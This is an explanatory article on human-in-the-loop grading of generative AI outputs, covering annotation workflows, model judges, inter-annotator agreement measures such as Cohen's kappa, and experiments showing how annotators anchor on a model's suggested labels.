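# Human-in-the-loop evaluation of generative AI outputs: how annotation pipelines work, fail and are audited

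## How annotators and language models share the grading

Human-in-the-loop evaluation is the grading of generative AI outputs by people and language models together. Outputs such as chatbot replies, summaries, translations and legal opinions either have no answer key or have so many acceptable wordings that a key would be of little use, so someone has to read and judge them. The people who do this are called annotators, or raters when they give scores. A model judge is a language model that does the same job, often on the outputs of other models. For *Illusions of the Gold Standard*, Mei, Hsu and colleagues (2026) read 284 papers from computational linguistics conferences of 2024 and 2025 in which people graded longer machine-written texts. Half of those papers also used a model judge.

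*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) sorts the research uses of human labels into three: building datasets, evaluating what a model wrote, and measuring how well people do at a task to set a baseline for models. Companies also use ratings to improve their products. Cox (2026), in *Inside 'Project Lily'*, reported that OpenAI has hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations and rate the replies for this purpose. Online platforms use labelled examples to train filters against harassment and fraud, a use that Kath, Badhe and colleagues (2026) survey in *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline*. Another use is testing model judges. Mei and colleagues counted how many papers at EMNLP, a large yearly conference, had people and a model judge grade the same qualities. The share rose from 4% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, then fell to 12% in 2025.

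### Why projects combine people and models

The most obvious reason to share grading with a language model is cost. Kunilovskaya and colleagues studied how research papers describe their annotators. Having at least two people read each of 41 papers took staff time worth about €6,300, or some €150 a paper. Running Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro over a much larger set, which yielded 1,603 usable papers, cost €8,300, or about €5 each. This comparison somewhat understates the cost of using the model, because the team needed the human labels to check whether the model's labels were reliable.

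Kath and colleagues note that human moderators cannot label examples fast enough to keep up with new slang and coded hate speech, whereas a model can label raw posts in bulk for people to review and correct. They add that automation often moves the need for human judgement elsewhere instead of removing it.

Specialists are scarce, so a first pass by a model saves their time, but their judgement is also the most valuable on hard material. In *Modernizing Ground Truth*, a paper on labelled data in education, Thomas, Borchers and colleagues (2026) want experienced teachers to define what gets labelled and to settle the difficult cases.

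Dietz (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, compares leaving all the grading to a language model to a fifth-grader grading their own essays. If the judge shares training data or habits with the system under test, its scores conflate sounding like a language model with answering the question. Human annotators bring an outside view, provided they form it themselves.

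### One answer, from sampling to score

An example comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), an evaluation programme of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its 2025 track tested AI systems that search documents and then write a reply. Participants had to produce answers of at most 400 words, with citations sentence by sentence. One question came from an imagined user interested in how sport affects society, from athletes' pay to equipment and training. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) uses this question as its running example.

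Sampling comes first, because annotators can't read every output. The track had 105 questions and more than 150 submissions. When NIST's assessors graded the search results, they had time only for each group's three highest-priority submissions, on 22 questions of the assessors' choice. This subset is useful, but it isn't an audit sample, which must be drawn at random so that its error rate can be used to estimate that of the whole set. Sampling is also loose in other research. In the papers that Mei and colleagues read, sample sizes ranged from 10 to 23,040 items, with a median of 170, and no paper had calculated beforehand how many items its comparison needed.

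The assessors work from a codebook, which contains the written definitions and rules for the labels. In TREC's codebook, a citation gives full support if the cited passage backs all of a sentence, partial support if it backs some of it, and no support otherwise. A sentence with no citation counts as unsupported.

*Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) describes how projects usually develop a codebook. In a pilot, several people label the same documents, the project measures how much they agree, and its leaders rewrite whatever caused confusion. Later recruits practise on documents with known labels. Mei and colleagues put their own codebook through four rounds of labelling and revision, then trained new annotators for three weeks.

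Assessors trained by NIST work through the questions one at a time. For each sentence of the sports answer, an assessor reads the first document cited and picks a level of support. One example sentence states that Jackie Robinson's breaking of racial barriers still resonates, though inequality and representation remain critical concerns. The document mentions Robinson's entrance into baseball but does not back the whole sentence, so the label is partial support.

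In many projects, a second person then reviews the label, and disagreements are settled by a further reviewer or a discussion, a step called adjudication. For the 41 papers in Kunilovskaya and colleagues' study, two annotators worked independently, compared their labels and discussed the differences, and a third decided any that remained. This procedure produces reference labels, which a project treats as correct when it scores annotators or models. For expert work, *Thomson* (2026) similarly recommends independent annotation before any discussion, followed by targeted reconciliation rather than a second look at everything. About 30% of the papers that Mei and colleagues read report how disagreements were resolved. Among these, the most common methods were majority vote (38%), averaging (24%) and a consensus process (17%).

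Aggregation turns the labels into a number. TREC counts full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0. Suppose an answer has three sentences: the first cites a passage that partly supports it, the second a passage that fully supports it, and the third cites nothing. Weighted precision divides the total by the number of citations:

(0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75

Weighted recall divides the same total by the number of sentences:

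(0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.5

The same three labels give a respectable or mediocre score, depending on whether the missing citation counts. The reported score combines many such answers, so readers see little of the choices behind it.

### Forms a grade can take

Mei and colleagues found yes-or-no judgements in 26% of the papers, pairwise comparisons in 22%, questionnaire-style agreement scales in 22%, numeric scales in 21%, sorting into categories in 13% and ranking in 3%. Some papers use more than one format.

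Pass/fail grading is quick but doesn't record degrees of quality. A scale does, but only if its steps have clear meanings. On TREC's 0-to-4 scale for search results, a 2 means that the passage covers one part of the question, a 3 means two or three parts, and a 4 means four or more. By contrast, the scale in Tavakoli and Zamani (2025), *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, runs from "very bad" to "very good", so the rater alone decides where "good" ends.

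Pairwise comparison avoids the problem by requiring only a choice of the better of two answers, which people tend to find easier. However, the better answer may still be bad, and the label does not record this. In a list-wise variant, Tavakoli and Zamani show all the candidate answers for a query together and ask for a rating of one to five stars for each, with ties allowed.

A rubric is a codebook that assigns scores. Its items break a large judgement into small ones. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, gives 90 of 100 points to the steps German examiners look for: stating the legal question, defining the rule, applying it to the facts and concluding. TREC and Dietz use "nuggets", short pieces of information that a response should contain. Dietz's tool sorts them into must have, should have and avoid. Dietz argues that a single score for a long reply is hard to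 produce and interpret, while a dispute over nuggets can at least be traced to a particular one. However, a rubric gives no credit for merits its writer did not foresee.

Experts usually grade machine translation by marking errors. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), annotators mark the faulty stretch of text and name the kind of error. In Error Span Annotation, a cheaper scheme, they mark the text but don't name the kind of error. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) reports that this saves time and, according to the scheme's designers, lets people without specialist training do the work.

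### Five ways to divide the work

Project Lily is a current example of grading done by people alone. Cox reports that its contractors read a conversation, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique a set of replies. No machine suggestions influence their reading of the user's intent or their assessment of the replies, but they also have no help with either, and Dietz points out that even trained experts get tired, contradict themselves and miss details.

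*A model suggests and people correct.* TREC had several models draft nuggets for each question. In one of its settings, NIST's assessors then rewrote unclear nuggets, split complicated ones and changed their importance ratings before a model matched them to the answers. In some translation projects, people likewise revise error markings that a model has proposed instead of starting from a clean text; *Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reviews several of these projects.

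Seeing a model's suggestion first can sway a person's later judgement, an effect called anchoring. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual dataset, therefore starts with blind annotation, in which annotators commit to a label before they see the model's. An expert then adjudicates the disagreements. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026), a method for historical documents, shows reviewers two conflicting model outputs, so they have no single suggestion to accept without checking.

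*Routing by confidence.* The model labels every item, and a rule sends the doubtful ones to people. *Double Triangle Annotation* calls this the dominant hybrid strategy. Tavakoli and Zamani set it up for the follow-up questions with which search engines clarify a vague query, using models from 2023 and 2024:

1. People label a small part of the data, between 5% and 15%.
2. Four language models label the same part, each stating how confident it is.
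3. A majority vote picks the label. The average of the stated confidences, and their spread across the models, measure how doubtful it is.
4. The researchers use the human labels to choose a confidence threshold, and apply it to the remaining data. People then label only the items that the rule flags.

Human judgments provide the standard for setting the model's confidence threshold, and people later judge the hard cases. This approach depends on the model being well calibrated, meaning that its stated confidence matches the share of cases it gets right. When it is 90% confident, it should be right nine times in ten.

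*A model judge grades everything and people check a part.* In *BenGER*, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini marks the legal answers against the rubric without being told who or what wrote them, and several human graders mark a subset to check the judge's marks against their own. Mei and colleagues took the same approach in their own survey. Language models screened thousands of papers, and the researchers then read a random audit sample of 50 rejected papers to estimate how many the screening had wrongly thrown out.

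Dietz would involve people earlier, when the grading criteria are set. In Dietz's tool, an expert highlights passages or writes notes on what matters. The model may tidy the wording into a nugget and search for it in every answer, but it may not add nuggets of its own. This is probably the better use of an expert's time when the main difficulty is knowing what a good answer contains, but it helps less when the difficulty is recognising whether a given answer contains it.

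*People review other people's work.* Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, describes contractors who check the ratings of other OpenAI contractors, including for undisclosed use of AI. These reviewers may not use AI themselves, not even a grammar checker, and must go by the overall pattern of a person's work. In translation, *MQM Re-Annotation* has annotators revise earlier error markings. Review adds a second judgement and some discipline, but a reviewer who can see the first person's label is no more blind than one who can see a model's label.

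Real projects mix these arrangements. TREC ran a fully automatic version of its answer grading alongside one in which assessors edited the nuggets and another in which they also did the matching. A project can also count a model as one more annotator among the people, a role that Thomas and colleagues call "equal-party annotator".

### Reliability, validity and more than one right answer

A label is reliable if another annotator, or the same one a month later, would give the item the same label. It is valid if it measures what the project set out to measure. Thomas and colleagues give an example of labels that are reliable but not valid. Annotators who count raised hands as "student engagement" will agree very well with one another, but they will miss every student who is engaged and quiet. Agreement statistics, the usual evidence of label quality, measure only reliability.

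How much reliability to expect depends on how much interpretation the task takes. Checking whether a tutor mentioned a student's name takes almost none. Graders have to interpret more when they decide whether a student's ten-second pause was deep thought or distraction, or whether a tutor's hint was good support or gave the answer away, which experienced teachers can disagree about. Chatbot grading includes both kinds of task. Whether a cited page supports a sentence is mostly a factual question, but OpenAI's guide for Project Lily also calls for replies to be "appropriately warm", and two careful raters can disagree about that without either being wrong.

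On a factual task, a reference label can be right or wrong, and better checking will make it more accurate. When a task has several defensible answers, the label records a decision, which projects make in different ways. Tavakoli and Zamani take the majority vote of crowdworkers, Kunilovskaya and colleagues use a consensus reached in discussion, and the *WhoSaidIt* team relies on an expert's ruling. A model that loses points against such a label may only have given the answer that a sensible minority would choose.

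Thomas and colleagues object to researchers who discuss disagreements until the agreement figure looks high enough, because this can remove real ambiguity from the data. They would let annotators give an item more than one label and record their confidence. This preserves the ambiguity but makes scoring harder, because most formulas require one correct answer per item.

### Where error can enter

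- People who choose a sample by preference or convenience may end up with items unlike the rest.
- A vague codebook leaves annotators to invent the missing rules, and *Thomson* cites an analysis in which 77% of human-evaluation guidelines had at least one recurring flaw, such as an ambiguous definition or an unclear scale.
- Annotators tire, and they also revise their standards as they go, which researchers call criteria drift.
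- Some annotators do not do the job: one contractor told Cox of choosing replies at random or picking the worst on purpose, and others hand the work to a chatbot.
- Reviewers of suggested labels can fall into over-reliance, following the model where it is wrong and doing worse than they would have done without it.
- A routing rule based on confidence keeps people away from exactly those items on which the model is sure of itself and mistaken.
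- Model judges can favour answers for their citations or their technical formatting, whatever the content, as Thomas and colleagues warn.
- Adjudicators can impose one answer where two were defensible.
- An average can hide a serious failure on a few items behind good marks on the others.
- Authors leave out the details a reader would need to spot any of this: more than half of the papers that Mei and colleagues read report seven or fewer of 20 basic facts about their human evaluation.

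## What agreement between annotators can and cannot show

Most projects judge their labels by having two or more people label the same items and measuring how often they agree. Without an answer key, they often have few other ways to check. But agreement is good evidence of accuracy only if the annotators worked separately and each item has one right answer. Annotators who are shown a model's suggestion aren't working separately, and a lot of chatbot grading involves items with no single right answer.

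### Percent agreement, kappa and alpha

Percent agreement is the share of items to which two annotators gave the same label. It is easy to understand, but annotators who never read the answers can still score well on it. If two annotators each toss a coin to choose between pass and fail, they will agree about half the time.

Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

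Here p_o is the observed agreement, and p_e is the agreement to expect if each annotator handed out labels at random, in the proportions that annotator actually used. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for anything worse. Suppose two annotators each pass half the answers and agree on 90% of them. By chance they would both pass 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% and both fail another 25%, so p_e is 0.5:

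κ = (0.9 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.80

In its basic form kappa compares two annotators and treats all disagreements alike, so four stars against five counts the same as one star against five. Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of annotators, copes with missing labels and can weight disagreements by their size. It works from disagreement:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected from shuffling all the labels at random among the items. For star ratings, disagreement is often measured as the squared distance, so a gap of one star counts as 1 and a gap of four stars counts as 16. With two annotators and unordered categories, alpha and kappa have almost the same value.

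The choice of measure can change how strong agreement looks. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared 21 model judges with human experts on MT-Bench, a set of 2,391 comparisons between two chatbot answers. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the experts 84.9% of the time, but its kappa was only 0.511. The paper attributes the gap to chance agreement, which can't be the whole explanation. If the three labels (first answer, second answer, tie) were equally common, chance agreement would be a third, and 84.9% would give a kappa of 0.77. The percentage leaves out every item that the experts called a tie, and disagreements over ties probably account for much of the remaining gap. On RewardBench, where one answer is always preferred, the same judge had 95.6% agreement and a kappa of 0.898, which are much closer. Comparing a percentage with a kappa can therefore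 mislead when the two cover different items.

### When nearly every answer passes

Now suppose the chatbot is good, and each annotator passes 90% of its answers. They still agree on 90% of the items. By chance, though, they would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so p_e rises to 0.82:

κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44

The counts for 100 answers make the difference easier to see.

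| | Each annotator passes 50 | Each annotator passes 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 45 | 85 |
| Both fail | 45 | 5 |
| They disagree | 10 | 10 |
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Kappa | 0.80 | 0.44 |

In the right-hand column, each annotator failed ten answers, but only five were the same. This is poor agreement if the evaluation is meant to find bad answers, and the 90% figure obscures it. An annotator who passed every answer without reading it would also agree 90% of the time with a colleague who passed 90%, but kappa would be 0.

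Percent agreement can also mislead when the judges are models. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) had three models label the same answers for the treatment advice they contained. Percent agreement was high in one category, but only because its labels were so heavily skewed toward one value. Kappa averaged 0.118 across all the categories.

Kappa can also understate agreement. Gwet, in *large sample variance of fleiss generalized kappa*, cites two 1990 papers by Feinstein and Cicchetti that describe cases in which kappa is unduly low although the raters agree almost perfectly. *The development and evaluation of the Patient-Controlled Admission Fidelity Checklist* reports an extreme example, in which eight raters applied a checklist to 20 patient-record extracts. On one item they agreed 97% of the time, with a kappa of 0.027 (in Fleiss' version, which handles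 more than two raters). On five other items all the raters gave the same answer every time, and kappa is undefined because chance agreement is 1 and the formula divides by zero. The sample contained too few of the rare cases to test whether the raters could recognise one, so the low kappa doesn't show that they were careless.

Some researchers use prevalence-adjusted and bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK). *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) used it when three experts reviewed a model's annotations of 25 records of AI systems at work. The experts agreed with one another 92.6% of the time, with a PABAK of 0.853. But for a choice between two labels, PABAK is twice the percent agreement minus one. Both columns of the table above would therefore get 0.80, which would again hide the problem with the failing answers. Publishing the four counts, or at least the agreement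 on the rare label, is more informative than publishing any of these coefficients.

### Errors that annotators share

Kappa corrects for agreement by chance, but not for agreement that arises because annotators make the same mistake. In *Neither Valid nor Reliable?*, Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues (2025) trace unreliable measurements to random errors and invalid ones to systematic errors, which skew results in one direction. Only random errors reliably lower agreement, because annotators can share systematic ones.

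*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) warns that systematic errors can bias a study's conclusions even when accuracy and agreement are both high. For example, a model that consistently mislabels one topic may barely lower the overall figures but make any comparison involving that topic unreliable.

A judge can also be consistent and wrong. Norman and colleagues ran their judges several times on the same comparisons. Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba, was almost perfectly consistent, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992. Yet it was biased toward one of the two answer positions. When the researchers showed each pair of answers in both orders, the answer in that position won about 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased judge.

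### What copying does to kappa

Suggested labels give annotators a common source of error. To see how much this can matter, suppose half the answers in a pass-or-fail task deserve to pass. Two annotators who see no suggested labels are each right 80% of the time, and a model is right 70% of the time. All their errors are independent and equally likely on good and bad answers.

Without suggestions, the annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

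0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Each of them passes half the answers, so chance agreement is 0.5, and

κ = (0.68 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.36

The model agrees with either annotator on

0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62

of the items. Now show the annotators the model's labels, and suppose that each copies the label on a random 80% of items and judges the rest unaided. Each annotator's accuracy is now

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.72

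How often the two agree depends on who copied:

- Both copy on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of items, and there they always agree.
- Exactly one copies on 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of items. That sets the model's label against an annotator's own judgement, and the two agree 62% of the time.
- Neither copies on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of items, where they agree 68% of the time, as before.

Altogether:

0.64 + 0.32 × 0.62 + 0.04 × 0.68 = 0.866

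κ = (0.866 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.73

The model's agreement with an annotator is complete on the copied items and unchanged on the others:

0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.62 = 0.924

So the annotators have become less accurate, while every figure that a project would normally publish has improved.

| | Blind | Copying 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator accuracy | 80% | 72% |
| Agreement between annotators | 68% | 87% |
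| Kappa | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| Model's agreement with an annotator | 62% | 92% |
| Agreed labels that are wrong | 6% | 25% |
| Model's score against the agreed labels | 68% | 99% |

The last two rows matter because many projects accept a label once two people agree on it and send only the disagreements to adjudication. When annotators work blind, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of items, which is 6% of the items they agree on. With copying, each annotator is wrong on 84% of the items that the model got wrong (the 80% copied, plus a fifth of the remaining 20%), so both are wrong on 0.84 × 0.84, or about 71%, of the model's errors. Those items make up 21% of all items and a quarter of the agreed ones, and no adjudicator would see them. Both annotators contradict the model on fewer than 1% of items. A project that used their agreed labels as reference labels would therefore conclude that a model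 with 70% accuracy was right 99% of the time.

Copying the model's answers raises kappa whether the model is good or bad. If the model were right 90% of the time, the same amount of copying would raise annotator accuracy to 88% and kappa to 0.81. If the model's answers were coin tosses, accuracy would fall to 56%, but kappa would still reach 0.65. Kappa here mainly reflects how much the annotators copied, and is a poor guide to whether copying made them more accurate.

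Real annotators don't copy suggestions at random. They presumably rely on a suggestion more when they are unsure and reject some that are plainly wrong, which would reduce the damage. Blind annotators don't make fully independent errors either, since a hard item is hard for everyone. The exact figures therefore can't be used as predictions, but agreement does rise in practice. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), full agreement among five annotators rose from 8% of items to 38% when GPT-4's labels were already filled in. More elaborate statistics don't automatically fix the problem, because standard Dawid-Skene aggregation, which estimates each annotator's reliability from the pattern of labels, also assumes independent errors.

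### Sixty labels and no corrections

*From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports near-perfect agreement between annotators. The study tested how well language models plan disaster-response work, such as choosing tools for mapping floods and passing each tool's results to the next. The models produced many candidate plans for each task, and the most frequent plan was selected. Sometimes a plan counted as wrong was selected over a correct one. The researchers sampled 60 of these cases to find out whether the selected plans were really wrong or differed from the reference plan only in form.

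OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro first labelled each case as a wrong tool, a wrong flow of information or a harmless difference, using the task, the reference plan, the winning plan and the tool descriptions. Three human reviewers then each went through all 60 cases with the model's labels in front of them, and none changed a label. The final count was 35 wrong tools, 22 wrong flows and three harmless differences.

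Kappa for any two of these reviewers would be exactly 1. Chen and colleagues don't calculate it, and they rightly describe the result as "unanimous human confirmation rather than an independent interannotator agreement study". With a reference plan to compare against, the task was fairly factual, and a strong model may well have got all 60 right. But the record would be the same whether the reviewers checked carefully and found nothing to correct or only glanced at each label.

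A simple program that looks for plans with the same steps in a different order picked out the three cases the model had labelled harmless and none of the other 57. This supports those three labels, but the program could not have recognised other kinds of harmless difference, and it did not test the split between wrong tools and wrong flows. The paper also gives a 95% confidence interval of 86.3% to 98.3% for the share of real errors. This interval accounts for the small sample but assumes the labels are correct, so it would be just as narrow if the reviewers had approved every label without checking it.

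### When people agree with the model more than with each other

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, the three experts agreed with the model 95.7% of the time and with each other 92.6% of the time. The paper takes this as a sign that the model's annotations are about as good as the experts'. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), a large collection of categorised web pages, reports a similar result. Six people labelled documents in two groups of three, and each had a higher average kappa with two strong language models than with the other people.

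It is tempting to suspect copying whenever this happens, but a good model can produce the pattern without any. If two blind annotators are each right 80% of the time and a model is right 90% of the time, the annotators agree with each other on 68% of a balanced pass-or-fail task, and each agrees with the model on

0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

of it. In the copying example, where the model was the *least* accurate of the three, the figures were 87% between annotators and 92% with the model. The order is the same in both cases. Only labels made blind can separate a model that is better than the annotators from a model that the annotators followed, and the same goes for formal comparisons such as the alternative annotator test, which asks whether a model could stand in for one of the people on a panel.

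### Disagreement as information

So far we have assumed that each answer deserves either a pass or a fail. When several judgments of an answer are defensible, disagreement between annotators may be the most informative part of the data.

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* identifies two sources of indeterminacy. An item is ambiguous if it lacks the context needed to tell what a speaker meant. A task is vague if its central concept is poorly defined, as "stereotype" often is. More context may settle an ambiguous item, and a better codebook may settle a vague task, up to a point.

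*Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, describes a fault in the codebook. Annotators marked whether a sentence expressed an evaluation, but the instructions did not make clear whether an implied evaluation counted, so the researchers could not tell afterwards whether an annotator had meant an explicit or an implied one. They suggest having annotators mark the words that led to the label, which would show where two people had read the same sentence differently. For subjective tasks, they also suggest a "perspectivist" approach, which keeps the different labels instead of assuming one true label for each item.

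Annotators can disagree because an item is ambiguous or because they were careless, and a single kappa doesn't distinguish the two. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) sets out predictions that could. If the text or the codebook is the cause, the items that divide one group of annotators should also divide another group and language models, and rewriting the codebook should raise agreement. Random slips would fall on different items in each group.

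A majority vote discards information about how much annotators disagreed. Five annotators who split three to two and five who agree unanimously both produce a single label.

Keeping the full count of votes is better, but may still not be enough. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "rating indeterminacy" for items on which a rater could reasonably give more than one rating. Most evaluations make the rater pick one, which the paper calls "forced choice". Its alternative is a "response set", in which the rater ticks every rating that seems reasonable.

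To see what forced choice loses, imagine 100 people deciding whether each of two comments is toxic.

- For the first comment, 60 people think that only "yes" is reasonable and 40 think that only "no" is.
- For the second, 20 think that only "yes" is reasonable. The other 80 would accept either answer and, made to choose, split evenly.

Both comments end up with 60 votes for "yes" and 40 for "no", but a judge that answers "no" contradicts 60 people on the first comment and only 20 on the second. More yes-or-no votes would not reveal this difference. The study's first version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), proves that even if raters never make mistakes, forced-choice ratings reveal their underlying views only when the options cover every combination of answers a rater might find reasonable. For a yes-or-no question, it can be enough to add "maybe"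 and tell raters to use it whenever both answers seem reasonable.

People and models may also break ties differently. Suppose that people who find both answers reasonable usually choose "not toxic", while a model that would also accept both usually chooses "toxic". Their measured agreement will be poor even though they accept the same answers. A worse model that breaks ties as people do can score higher. Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial models on 11 rating tasks and found that judges selected by the usual forced-choice methods performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets.

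In one case in the first version, five models from 2023 and 2024 rated online comments for toxicity. The human data combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one category, so the researchers had to assume what share of the people who chose it would also have accepted "toxic". If the share was 30%, picking the judge that agreed most with the majority vote led to one whose decisions to allow or block a comment matched the human raters' on 55% of comments, while another of the five would have matched on 84%. If the share was 20% or less, the same method picked the best judge. How much worse the chosen judge is therefore depends on a share that forced-choice data do not contain, which is a good reason to collect response sets for at least part of a sample.

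In the same team's simulations, a decision to allow or block an item based on one rating differed from the decision of the whole population of raters on 30% of items. Going from one to three ratings per item helped more than the choice of agreement measure did. One rating with a fully specified set of options did about as well as three ratings without such a set.

Chehbouni and colleagues also cite work by Elangovan and colleagues showing that when annotators are very unsure, as on a subjective task with poor instructions, the correlation between a model judge's scores and theirs can look artificially high.

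### What counts as a good kappa

Researchers usually interpret kappa using a published scale, but the scales disagree. The best known is by Landis and Koch, who call 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment* notes that Landis and Koch themselves called their divisions arbitrary. On Altman's scale, which *The clubfoot assessment protocol (CAP)* uses, 0.61 to 0.80 is "good". McHugh calls 0.60 to 0.79 only "moderate".

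*Evaluating inter-rater reliability* justifies McHugh's stricter scale for kappa by arguing that it would be dangerous to call 61% agreement "substantial" in a clinical laboratory, where a 40% error rate would be serious. The caution is sensible, but the argument treats kappa as a percentage. On a balanced pass-or-fail task, a kappa of 0.61 means that two people agree about 80% of the time. Citations add to the confusion about scales. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* cites McHugh for an industry standard that counts 0.60 as strong agreement, but McHugh's own "strong" category starts at 0.80.

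A cut-off should at least accept better labels and reject worse ones. The annotators from the copying example can be used to test this because their true accuracy is known. The table adds a batch in which 90% of the answers deserve to pass. The two blind annotators are still right 80% of the time and still agree on 68% of items, but each now passes 74% of the answers. This raises chance agreement to 0.615 and lowers kappa to 0.17.

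| How the annotators work | Accuracy | Kappa | Landis and Koch | Altman | McHugh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, half the answers deserve a pass | 80% | 0.36 | fair | fair | minimal |
| Blind, nine in ten deserve a pass | 80% | 0.17 | slight | poor | none |
| Copying a coin toss 80% of the time | 56% | 0.65 | substantial | good | moderate |
| Copying a model that is right 70% of the time | 72% | 0.73 | substantial | good | moderate |
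| Copying a model that is right 90% of the time | 88% | 0.81 | almost perfect | very good | strong |

A minimum agreement of 0.60 would reject the blind annotators and accept the pair who mostly copied coin flips. A minimum of 0.80 works better on this table, but only because the one model that annotators followed closely enough to reach 0.80 happens to be a good one.

Kappa cut-offs correspond to levels of accuracy if labels are blind, classes are balanced, and two annotators are equally accurate and make independent errors. Kappa then equals (2a − 1)², where a is each annotator's accuracy. A kappa of 0.60 implies that each is right about 89% of the time, and 0.80 implies about 95%. Few projects check whether they meet these conditions.

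Agreement also depends on the number of categories. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) graded a language model's replies on a five-level scale, partly to find out whether they contained a correction. One human and one model annotator reached a kappa of 0.42. Collapsing the same labels into two levels raised it to 0.76, which moved the data from below a 0.60 cut-off to above it without any change in the annotators' judgements. When a second human replaced the model, the two-level kappa fell to 0.68 and the five-level kappa rose, though the paper gives the latter as 0.45 in one passage and 0.54 in another. The model had agreed with the first annotator about what counted as a correction but had missed finer distinctions that both people made.

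Thomas and colleagues found recommended minimums for kappa ranging from 0.4 to 0.8, and argue that the right one depends on the task and on how the labels will be used. One well-known method of observing pupils' engagement requires new observers to reach a kappa of 0.6 for certification, because its results are based on totals over many observations, in which individual errors tend to cancel out. They also describe classroom-video labels with over 90% raw agreement but low kappa, where annotators saw the same events but marked slightly different start and end times. They suggest that a dataset with low kappa can still contain a useful subset, because a difficult item that people with different backgrounds all label the same way is probably a clear example.

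Thomas and colleagues would use kappa to find where and why annotators disagree, rather than as a pass mark. A more direct check is whether the finding changes with the annotator. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, the five-level kappa would have fallen below most cut-offs, but with either pair of annotators, the same eleven prompts led to a correction, and none did in the control group.

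## Experiments in which annotators see the model's label

The copying calculation in the previous section assumed a rate at which annotators follow a model. Experiments can measure this rate by showing suggested labels to some annotators and not to others. If the suggestions cause anchoring, an effect the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described in 1974, the assisted annotators' labels will be closer to the model's. Detecting over-reliance on wrong suggestions also requires knowing the correct labels, and some of the clearest evidence of anchoring comes from tasks with no correct label.

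### The MIT experiment

In July 2025, Hope Schroeder, Deb Roy and Jad Kabbara of MIT published *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, a paper on an experiment with 410 crowdworkers and more than 7,000 annotations. They preregistered their hypotheses before collecting the data.

The texts came from small-group conversations in New York in 2022 about the pandemic, community organisations and the decision to get vaccinated. Community workers had written a codebook of 20 themes for them, such as family and friends as an influence on health decisions, or mistrust of the vaccine. The researchers sampled 200 quotations. Five annotators read each one and ticked every theme that applied. Each annotator handled about 20 quotations and belonged to one of four groups:

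- The control group saw no suggestions.
- A second group saw GPT-4's labels in a list below the quotation, headed "Suggested tags".
- A third group saw the same list, headed "Suggested tags from AI".
- For a fourth group, the interface highlighted GPT-4's labels among the answer options.

A theme became the crowd's label if at least three of the five annotators ticked it. The researchers also ran the plain list with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta. They repeated the control and the GPT-4 list on 200 quotations from Boston, using a codebook of 41 themes.

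Their main measure is overlap. For each quotation, let A be the set of themes that the model suggested and H the set that the crowd chose:

overlap = |A ∩ H| / |A|

The overlap is the share of the model's suggestions that the crowd also chose, averaged over all quotations for which the model suggested something. If GPT-4 suggests four themes and the crowd chooses two of them and three others, the overlap is 50%, because themes that people add themselves don't count.

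| Annotators who had to agree | Overlap with GPT-4, control group | Overlap with GPT-4, groups shown its labels |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| 5 of 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

The rise from 8% to 38% mentioned in the previous section comes from the last row, so it describes GPT-4's suggestions rather than whole quotations. The 38% is for the group with highlighted labels. Telling annotators that the tags came from an AI changed the figure in the first row by at most six points. Llama's suggestions influenced annotators less, with an overlap of 65% at three of five.

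### Scoring a model against labels it influenced

Projects often use crowd labels like these to score a model, and the usual score is F1. It combines precision, the share of the model's labels that are right, with recall, the share of the right labels that the model found:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall both are.

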